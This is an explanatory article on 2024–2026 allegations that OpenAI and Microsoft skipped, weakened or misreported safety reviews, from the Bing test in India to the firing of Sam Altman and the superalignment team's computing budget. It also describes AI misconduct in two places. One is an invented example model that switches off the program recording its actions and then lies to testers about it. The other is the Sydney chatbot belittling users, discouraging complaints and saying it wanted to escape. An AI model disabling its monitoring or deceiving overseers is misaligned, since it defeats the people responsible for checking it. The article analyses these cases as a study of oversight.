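# Hidden findings or weak safeguards: what former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff alleged in 2024–2025

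## Two kinds of allegation and how to tell them apart

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2024 and 2025, people who had worked at the two companies, including engineers, researchers and former members of OpenAI's board, publicly accused them of failing on safety. They did so in social media posts, press interviews, an open letter of June 2024 and testimony to the US Senate. More came out under oath in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

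Accusing a company of hiding that its model did X is different from accusing it of never properly checking whether the model does X, and a company can be guilty of one but not the other. To support the first accusation, an accuser has to show that there was something to hide, while the second only requires knowing how the checking went. Saunders (2024), who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, made the second accusation in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee. He wrote that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" and might miss dangerous capabilities in future models, but he did not write that it had found such a capability and hidden it.

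### Three definitions

A suppressed finding is a result or observation of dangerous model behaviour that a company had and knowingly kept from people it should have told. An allegation of this kind has to pass four tests:

1. A result existed. Somebody ran a test, or watched the model do something, and came away with more than a hunch.
2. It showed dangerous behaviour by a model. That includes abilities that a test brings out, such as giving a beginner working help with a weapon.
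3. Decision-makers knew of it.
4. They kept it from people they should have told.

Most of the argument is over the fourth part, which requires deciding who was owed the information. In 2024 there was little law to settle this. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complained that AI companies had only weak obligations to share safety information with governments and none to share it with civil society. In most of these cases, then, the duty has to come from elsewhere, usually a company's own published promises or a board's need to know what goes on in the company it governs. The law has since changed. In May 2026 OpenAI published a governance document that ties its model reporting and other practices to a California transparency act and to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026), but it would be unfair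 to judge a 2023 decision by those rules.

Weak process means that testing, review, security, staffing or oversight was missing, rushed, bypassed or underfunded, regardless of how the model behaves. A company that skipped a test and happened to release a harmless model still had a weak process.

Misreported process is a false or incomplete account, given to a board, staff or the public, of whether the company took a safety step or needed to. It fits neither group cleanly because someone conceals something, as with a suppressed finding, but what they conceal is a failed safeguard, and the people involved may not know anything bad about the model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a case that did not depend on what the model could do. She testified in a deposition that chief executive Sam Altman wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to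 bypass an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

A false report about a safeguard matters even if the model turns out to be safe, because directors who receive one have little reason to trust reports about the other safeguards. Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept that even if the model proves safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He was assuming the facts, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but the argument doesn't depend on his testimony.

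Someone can misreport a process without lying. An executive, for example, may have misunderstood the lawyers. A claim that anyone meant to deceive needs its own evidence.

### An invented case, changed one fact at a time

Suppose a company called Tarn tests a model before release. In 14 of 200 trial runs, the model switches off the program that records its actions, then tells the tester that the program is still running. The tester writes this up, and the chief executive reads it. Tarn then tells its board and the public that testing found nothing of concern. This is a suppressed finding because all four parts of the definition hold.

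Now change one fact and leave the rest of the story alone.

- Tarn publishes the 14 runs. It has hidden nothing. Critics may think the release reckless, but they are then disputing Tarn's judgement and not its honesty.
- The write-up sits in a shared folder and nobody with authority opens it. A dangerous result existed, but the people in charge did not know. That is weak process.
- The document that the chief executive buries is an economist's forecast that the model will put bookkeepers out of work. Tarn has withheld something that the public might well want to see. A forecast about jobs is still not dangerous behaviour by a model, so the second part fails.
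- Tarn cuts testing from three weeks to four days, and nobody gets round to the runs in which the model would have switched off the recorder. The model has exactly the same flaw as before, but Tarn has no result to hide. This is weak process again.

If, in the version with four days of testing, the chief executive also tells the board that testing lasted the full three weeks, Tarn's process is misreported as well as weak.

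Under the four-part test, a company that would rather not know about a flaw can avoid the charge of suppression by cutting its safety testing short, because it will then have no finding to suppress. That classification is correct, but it doesn't reflect well on the company. Weak process can leave the public worse off than a suppressed finding does, since nobody inside or outside the company knows about the flaw.

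### How a frontier model gets tested and released

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an outline from November 2026, divides a model's path to public use into three stages: research, when staff keep the model in a sealed-off computing environment; internal deployment, when employees use it under close monitoring; and external deployment. Developers can test the model at any stage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes commitments to test during training, before deployment and after it.

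Some testers are outside red teamers, people whom a developer asks to provoke a model into misbehaving. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 of them from 29 countries, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They had access to successive versions of the model over several months.

A system card, which Google calls a model card, is the developer's public report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. An outsider would look there for a dangerous result, so a late or missing card is relevant to the fourth part of the test, but it does not show that there was such a result to report.

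The Preparedness Framework, first issued in December 2023, is OpenAI's published policy for testing models for catastrophic risks and deciding whether to release them. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), addresses "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds for each area, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training to create a known threat, and "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

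In outline, staff run automated tests on the model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. If it has crossed one, staff set out the planned protections in a Safeguards Report, and the group judges whether they are good enough. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which can accept or reject it. A board committee oversees the decisions.

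The advisory group only advises, so leaders can overrule it without breaking the policy. The policy also covers only releases that could plausibly cross a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, so a minor update can go out without the full procedure. An employee who sees a model released without testing may therefore have seen either a breach of the policy or an exemption it allows.

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each of the three areas it tracks and its reasons for going ahead. It may redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety. This is the closest thing to a written standard for what OpenAI owes the public, though OpenAI wrote it and can change it. In the 2025 version, the company dropped persuasion from the areas it tracks, so the promise no longer covers results on how well a model manipulates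 people.

The policy has produced at least one alarming disclosure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It is now disputed who does these assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists, as Constantin (2026) records in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

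### Who oversaw OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI had no Preparedness Framework for most of 2023. New models were supposed to go before the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes a nonprofit board in complete control of the company and answerable only to its founding mission, that AI should benefit all of humanity. A nonprofit's directors choose the chief executive, judge his work against the mission and can dismiss him, but they do not run the organization day to day, as Schizer explained to the jury in Musk's suit.

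The directors depend on what the chief executive tells them. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018, testified that the structure could resist pressure from investors only if management kept the board informed, and that the directors came to have "real doubts" about what Altman was telling them. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Former directors later testified that they had dismissed him over his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. If OpenAI's executives knew something in 2023, the board is therefore the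 first candidate for "people they should have told".

### The main accusers

What an accuser can establish depends a good deal on where he or she sat.

- Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to November 2023 and set out her criticisms in September 2024, in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024). A director sees what executives report, and seldom the raw test results.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, served on the same board from November 2018 to November 2023. The jury in Musk's suit watched parts of her deposition on 7 May 2026.
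- William Saunders, the engineer who testified alongside Toner, resigned in February 2024, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. He could see the company's internal security and its alignment research at first hand.
- Jan Leike co-led the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI more capable than people. He left in May 2024. He knew what his team had asked for and what it got.
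- Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the same team. OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking in April 2024.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, helped to organise the open letter of June 2024. His job put him near the company's policy debates and further from the testing itself.
- Rosie Campbell worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of human-level AI. She left after learning in late 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve it, and testified in May 2026. She watched the company's priorities shift towards products.
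- Mira Murati, as chief technology officer, was closer to release decisions than anyone else here. The court saw her deposition on 6 May 2026. She now runs an AI company of her own.
- Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, signed the June 2024 letter, as did Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The letter contains no specific charge against Google DeepMind.

Few of these people had the job of testing models for dangerous capabilities. Most worked on governance, long-term research or oversight, so they were well placed to notice weak processes, but most of them could have missed a suppressed finding.

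### How much weight a claim can bear

The evidence comes in six grades, here from weakest to strongest.

1. Hearsay. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes.
2. An anonymous source in the press. The reporter normally knows who is talking, but the reader cannot judge the source's job or motives.
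3. A first-hand account from a named person, such as Leike's public complaint that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products".
4. Sworn testimony, where a false statement risks a perjury charge and the other side can ask questions. A statement to a Senate committee comes close.
5. A document from the time, such as an email, a contract or a test report, which does not depend on anyone's memory.
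6. An admission by the company. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company conceded that it had not monitored all the training and other runs in which its models used tools. That is weak process on OpenAI's own word.

Sworn testimony can still be hearsay. When McCauley testified about a "toxic culture" at OpenAI, she was passing on what the board had heard from others. Witnesses also have interests. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Murati competes with OpenAI, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, which makes a simple grudge less likely. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict is little help in grading these allegations because the suit was about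 whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. A company's denials should be graded too, and a spokesperson's unsworn statement does not rank very high.

### The wider charge

The separate cases share a general accusation that AI developers downplay the risks of their own systems. Hilton and colleagues wrote that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their models' limits, their protective measures and the level of risk, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They did not trust all of the companies to share this information voluntarily. Toner described a mismatch between how consequential the companies expect their technology to be and how seriously they treat its safety. She told senators that launch dates decide how much safety work gets done at some companies. Saunders thought the whole industry had an incentive to put speed first. In a June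 2024 response that Platformer reprinted, OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". A company can downplay risks by hiding what it knows about a model, or by speaking confidently about a model it has barely tested.

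## Safety reviews that were skipped or misreported at OpenAI and Microsoft

Some of the most specific allegations against OpenAI concern the Deployment Safety Board, through which OpenAI and Microsoft jointly reviewed new models. Microsoft allegedly tested GPT-4 on the public in India without the safety board's approval. Altman allegedly told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4 when it had approved only one, and allegedly told Mira Murati that a later model did not need the safety board's review. These events allegedly took place in 2022 and 2023, before most of the accusers had left the company.

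### The safety board's job

Microsoft (2023) described the arrangement to the British government for that year's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and reaching one triggered a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", such as Microsoft building an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing. Part of the reviewers' job was to find out what the model could do. Microsoft wrote that these procedures began in 2021 and that the companies had applied them to several frontier models, including GPT-4.

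By that description, a trial on ordinary members of the public looks like a deployment, even if it is called a test. But the thresholds allow for exemptions, as does OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework, so "this one doesn't have to go to the safety board" could sometimes be correct.

### The Bing test in India

In a June 2024 New York Times report, reprinted by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. People told him that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely. He also said that OpenAI's safety procedures in general rarely seemed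 to slow anything down.

The allegation that the safety board did nothing is worse for OpenAI than the allegation that Microsoft bypassed it. Microsoft could break the agreement without OpenAI's consent, but the two companies ran the board jointly, so OpenAI shares the blame if the board knew about the breach and let the rollout continue.

Kokotajlo heard all this secondhand, and Microsoft denied it. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. If Shaw was right about the model, Kokotajlo's complaint is unfounded, because a joint board for OpenAI's models would have no reason to review a Microsoft product that didn't use one.

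Shaw's answer does not fit well with what Microsoft wrote a year earlier. If the joint safety board's procedures dated from 2021 and the companies had applied them to GPT-4, it is odd that a predecessor body, rather than the board itself, approved GPT-4 in early 2023. Perhaps the procedures existed before a board of that name did. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that Microsoft's accounts of its own safety reviews need checking too.

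In February 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". GPT-4 did not exist in 2020, so the tests must have started with a different model. Microsoft could still have switched to a newer one two years later, so this statement doesn't settle whether the India tests used GPT-4 either.

The denial seems to have lasted until April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), they found that OpenAI had advised against the test in India and that Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's clearance. The same article reports that Microsoft confirmed, after the investigation came out, that it had tested GPT-4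 on Bing in India.

Microsoft's admission comes from an Indian news site's retelling that doesn't quote the company's statement, so it deserves less weight than a published correction would. It also covers only part of the dispute, since Microsoft could concede that GPT-4 was in the test and still maintain that it had whatever approval it needed. Even so, Shaw's most definite claim now looks wrong, and Kokotajlo's second-hand story looks right. The New Yorker's reporting and a book on Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey support Kokotajlo's claim that the approval was missing. Some of these accounts may come from the same insiders, but the claim is now much better supported than it was in 2024.

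According to GPT-4's system card, OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, after months of safety work. Anyone in India who talked to GPT-4 in late 2022 was therefore unknowingly using a model that OpenAI had not finished making safe.

Rosie Campbell, formerly of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the model in India was not itself a large risk. She worried about the precedent, because a company that expects to build far more dangerous systems has to get used to following its procedures while a lapse still does little harm. A single lapse need not set a precedent if people notice it, object and fix the procedure. Little is known about the reaction inside OpenAI, but Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of the open letter of June 2024, told The New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".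 He was probably in a position to know, because he wrote in a May 2024 post, reproduced by Fortune (2024), that he had left OpenAI "a little over a year ago", which puts him at the company when the test took place.

OpenAI's directors apparently heard about the test by accident. Madhyamam Online relays that someone told Tasha McCauley about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Whether Altman misled the directors depends on when he learned of the test, which the published account leaves unclear. According to that account, OpenAI advised against the test beforehand, but nobody disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both can be true if the advice came from staff below the leadership and Microsoft did not tell anyone that it had gone ahead. In that case, Altman may not have mentioned the test because he did not know about it.

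The skipped approval shows a weak safety process at Microsoft, and also at the safety board if it did nothing afterwards. If Altman knew about the test when he met the directors, he misreported the process to them by staying silent. Shaw's denial would also have misreported it, to the public, whether he knew the truth or had received bad information from colleagues. Only the reports that Bing was acting strangely might count as a suppressed finding.

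### The complaints about "Sidney"

In one such report, posted on a Microsoft support forum on 23 November 2022, a user complained about a Bing chatbot called "Sidney". The user copied hostile replies into the post, in which the chatbot called the user foolish and said that reporting it was useless because nobody would listen.

Fortune (2023) wrote about the complaint three months later, when the chatbot had become famous under the spelling "Sydney". Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023, and soon afterwards the New York Times published a front-page conversation in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Microsoft confirmed to Fortune that the Sydney of the Indian complaints was a precursor of the new Bing. So a user had described much the same misbehaviour on Microsoft's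 own website about eleven weeks before the launch.

At first sight, this looks like a suppressed finding. Someone saw the model do something and wrote it down, which counts as a result even though that person was a customer and not a tester.

The behaviour seems mildly dangerous. A rude chatbot is much less dangerous than one that helps somebody build a weapon, but a product that belittles people and discourages them from seeking help could do real damage to someone in a fragile state. Hostile replies are also a sign that the developer doesn't have the model under good control.

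It is unclear whether anyone in charge knew. Semafor reported that Microsoft had apparently missed some cases when it analysed its earlier tests, and executives may never have seen the forum posts. If so, the complaint was recorded but nobody with authority read it. Kokotajlo's account suggests otherwise, because he said that reports of strange behaviour alerted the safety board to the India tests. If he is right, somebody with authority read some reports, though not necessarily the forum posts, and those reports may have described something much milder.

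Even if the safety board had read every complaint, it would be hard to show that anyone hid them. The complaint of 23 November was on a public forum, where reporters found it in February. Ignoring a public complaint is negligent, but it doesn't conceal it. On this evidence, the Sidney posts show that Microsoft had a weak process for collecting and acting on users' reports, and as a result launched a product with a fault that its customers had already described.

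Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* retells a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cautioned Microsoft about building its early model into Bing, saying the model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, and that Microsoft launched anyway. If this is accurate, decision-makers at Microsoft knew about the problem from the people who had trained the model, which makes this case closer to suppression than the previous one.

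According to the report, OpenAI did not suppress what it had seen, since it told Microsoft, which was about to deploy the model. OpenAI might also have told the public, but the product was Microsoft's. Microsoft's defense is weaker. Its Bing page carried a general notice that "surprises and mistakes are possible", but hardly anyone would take that to mean that the chatbot might declare its love or become hostile to them. On the other hand, Microsoft had at first opened the new Bing only to a limited set of users and presented it as a preview, and the press reported the faults widely within days. Proving suppression would require something like an email in which Microsoft executives discussed specific hostile conversations and decided not to mention them. The Journal describes a decision to launch despite a warning, which is reckless if true, but is not the same as hiding the warning.

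OpenAI had also published some unflattering results about GPT-4 by then. Its March 2023 system card showed harmful answers from an early version of the model next to the released version's refusals, which suggests that the company was not trying to conceal how the raw model behaved.

### Three additions to GPT-4

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

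The allegation is that Altman misreported the safety review process. Nobody has alleged that he buried alarming results from tests of the other two enhancements.

The safety process itself may not have been weak. If OpenAI held back the two unapproved enhancements until the safety board had dealt with them, the board handled these controversial features as it was meant to, and the only failure was the false report to the directors. If OpenAI released them without approval, the case is much worse, because the false report would have hidden a skipped review.

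Hagey relied on insiders' accounts, and the claim about what Altman said concerns a meeting Toner attended as a director. Toner could compare what she had heard with what the safety board had decided, so the evidence is better than Kokotajlo's second-hand knowledge of India. The evidence about Altman's state of mind is weaker, because a busy chief executive may believe that a pending approval has come through, or may hear "no objections so far" as a yes. A single mistake of this kind would be little more than an embarrassment, but the directors gave it more weight because they thought it was part of a habit.

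In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show that Altman had on multiple occasions given the directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" that OpenAI had. As a result, she said, they could hardly know how well those processes were working or what needed to change. Hagey's later account of the three enhancements provides a concrete example that fits Toner's description.

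Her complaint is about the directors' ability to oversee safety, and she did not accuse Altman of hiding test results.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers' supposed clearance

In the best-documented of these disputes, Altman allegedly told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When counsel asked Murati in her deposition whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", Harrison Dupré reports.

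Hagey identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023. Hagey writes that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had given no such clearance. Murati swore that she had the model reviewed anyway.

GPT-4 Turbo was also the model in a hypothetical that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put to the governance expert David Schizer, in which a review was skipped and a false statement was made about it. Murati's account supports the claim that a false statement was made but contradicts the claim that the review was skipped. If she is right, the safeguard worked, but only because she distrusted her boss enough to check what he had told her.

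Altman's alleged statement could conceivably have been true. The agreement with Microsoft tied reviews to capability thresholds, and a lawyer might have concluded that a cheaper variant of an approved model did not cross one. The dispute is over whether any lawyer reached this conclusion and told Altman so. If none did, the alleged statement was a false account of the review process to staff, even if it later emerged that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review.

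Whether Altman lied is harder to establish. Murati's sworn "no" is evidence of what she believed about his honesty, but she could not know what he was thinking. He may have misread a message or mixed up two conversations with lawyers. However, Murati also described a wider pattern. According to the Khaleej Times, she complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and she called him deceptive at times towards her and others. His claim about what the lawyers had said fits that pattern, but she could easily check it with them, which is slight evidence of a misunderstanding.

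In the autumn of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, compiled a long memo about Altman for the independent directors. Hagey reports that it included screenshots of Murati's Slack messages, one of them about the supposed clearance for GPT-4 Turbo. In his own deposition in 2025, Sutskever confirmed that Murati had supplied most of the screenshots. Messages from the time are better evidence than a memory two and a half years old, but the memo, the book and the testimony don't independently confirm one another, because all three trace back to Murati.

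According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer thought a board cannot accept a skipped review, even of a safe model, because AI safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also called it unacceptable for Altman to fail to give the board complete and reliable information, a criticism that applies even where the review went ahead.

Schizer's independence is open to question. By his own estimate, Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000 by the time he testified, and he had never appeared as an expert witness before. Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson objected that he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer answered, correctly, that he didn't need to understand the technology to say what a nonprofit's board is responsible for. Nobody can know that a model is safe until someone has examined it, so a board that excuses a skipped review whenever the model turns out harmless is relying on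 luck. But the force of his testimony depends on facts that other witnesses had to prove, and Murati's evidence about the skipped review of GPT-4 Turbo went against Molo.

### Why the directors dismissed Altman

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, eleven days after the company announced GPT-4 Turbo. Their public explanation was only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They made Murati interim chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board.

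Because the directors said little at the time, their reasons came out in pieces over the next two and a half years, mostly from people with an interest in defending the decision. On the podcast, Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events at the company and in some cases "outright lying". She said the directors did not know in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. According to Hagey, they were also surprised to discover that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund.

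McCauley gave a similar account under oath. In the parts of her deposition that the jury saw, she sorted the directors' worries into "buckets": resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns that senior leaders at OpenAI had raised. She said Altman's behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events". She also connected her doubts about him to safety, saying the directors increasingly questioned whether they were exercising meaningful oversight when the stakes were about to rise.

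Shivon Zilis's testimony about the board's concern supports Toner's account of ChatGPT. Zilis's ties to Musk gave her a reason to help his case, but Toner had no such ties and had made the same complaint two years earlier. Together, their accounts are fairly strong evidence that the directors weren't kept informed about ChatGPT. They don't show that anyone skipped a safety test on it or that a test found a problem.

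Bret Taylor, who had become chair of OpenAI's board after the crisis, replied on the company's behalf that it was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He pointed to a review that the new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, and to the more than 95% of employees who had asked for Altman's return. The firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and did not come from concerns about product safety or security or the pace of development, and that his conduct did not require his removal.

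This reply is a weak answer to Toner's claim that Altman had misinformed the directors about safety processes. WilmerHale's conclusion concerns why the directors dismissed him, and a board can lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he told it about safety reviews, even if it doesn't think any product was unsafe. To rebut Toner, OpenAI would have had to show what Altman told the directors about the three enhancements and what the safety board had decided. It published only a summary of WilmerHale's review, which includes neither.

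The reply counts against a theory that circulated at the time, that the directors had discovered a frightening ability in an unreleased model and dismissed Altman over it. Toner and McCauley had good reason to mention such a discovery when they defended their decision, and neither did. They complained that they couldn't rely on what they heard, and several of their examples, such as the ownership of the Startup Fund, have nothing to do with safety. That fits Altman being careless with the truth in general better than it fits him covering up a dangerous result.

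We can't learn much about Altman's candour from the employees' support for him either. Murati, who gave some of the most damaging evidence against him, still wanted him to stay. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification and testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Someone can believe both that a chief executive misleads colleagues and that removing him overnight will wreck the company. Many employees also had shares whose value depended on OpenAI's survival.

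Campbell testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. Her concern bears on the weaker part of OpenAI's oversight, because directors who know less about safety will find it harder to notice when a report about a review is wrong. But this was her opinion of the new board's composition, and she did not identify a particular review that it had missed.

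### What the jury decided

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had abandoned the organisation's charitable purpose and turned it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He sought $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. The testimony about safety reviews was offered to support this argument, since if OpenAI's mission is to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, an executive who lets a model skip the safety board's review is neglecting that mission.

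On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors rejected the suit. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they found Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026). Musk called the outcome a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

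A statute of limitations bars lawsuits over old grievances, regardless of their merit. To apply it, the jurors had to decide when Musk's time to sue began. The limit was three years and he sued in 2024, so their answer implies a date in 2021 or earlier. Microsoft's test in India, Altman's report on the three enhancements and his conversation with Murati all came later. The jurors could therefore reach their verdict without deciding whether any of the safety testimony was true.

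Neither OpenAI nor Altman's critics can therefore fairly cite the verdict as a finding on whether he was honest about safety reviews. Murati's and McCauley's statements are still sworn evidence, with the same strengths and gaps as before the verdict. Even a ruling on the merits might have left them untested, because the jurors could have decided whether OpenAI had kept to its charitable purpose by looking only at its corporate structure and its deals with Microsoft.

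## Resources for long-term safety research at OpenAI

The Deployment Safety Board reviewed models ready or nearly ready for release. OpenAI also employed people to work on the longer-term problem of controlling AI much smarter than its makers. Some of them left in 2024, complaining that the company had given this work far too little computing power after publicly promising to supply it.

### The 20% promise

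OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment*, the 5 July 2023 announcement that launched the superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI's methods for making models follow human intentions relied on people judging what the models did, and people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. The company wrote that it had no way to control such a system, which it thought could arrive within the decade, and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problem.

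OpenAI planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it at vast scale to work out how to control later systems. This would take many graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, which OpenAI's product teams also needed. So OpenAI pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem, where "compute" means computing power. Leike wrote on Twitter that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

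The words "to date" mean that the 20% refers to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company published no schedule for delivering it. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power that month and its total then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800. The table shows how many units a year would go to long-term safety research under four readings of the promise.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of OpenAI's total in year 4 |
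|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 2% of the July 2023 amount for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 1.8% |

The words "to date" rule out a promise of a fifth of everything, as in the top row, though many people probably read the announcement that way. The other three rows follow possibilities listed by a person familiar with the team in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). That person said nobody had ever told the team which one applied. Even under the most generous of the three, a team that starts with a fifth of the company's computing power has a fortieth of it by the fourth year, although its own allocation has not been cut.

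### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 amount. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more capacity between reviews, but by these accounts management routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, then the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. If the accounts are right, Murati, who insisted on a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, also helped ration the safety researchers' chips, which makes it hard to divide OpenAI's leaders neatly into those who cared about safety and those who didn't.

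In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, lost his board seat and stopped working at the company. Without him, they said, nobody on the team had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the team had been short of it from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, but the second is worse for OpenAI. Losing Sutskever's support after a boardroom fight was bad luck, but a shortage from the beginning suggests that OpenAI announced the 20% without setting the chips aside.

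All of these people spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Saunders (2024), who had worked on the problem, gave a similar account under his own name, telling senators that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He may have been one of Kahn's sources, so his testimony may not be independent confirmation. Still, the accounts of refused requests are specific and consistent, and OpenAI has not publicly rebutted them.

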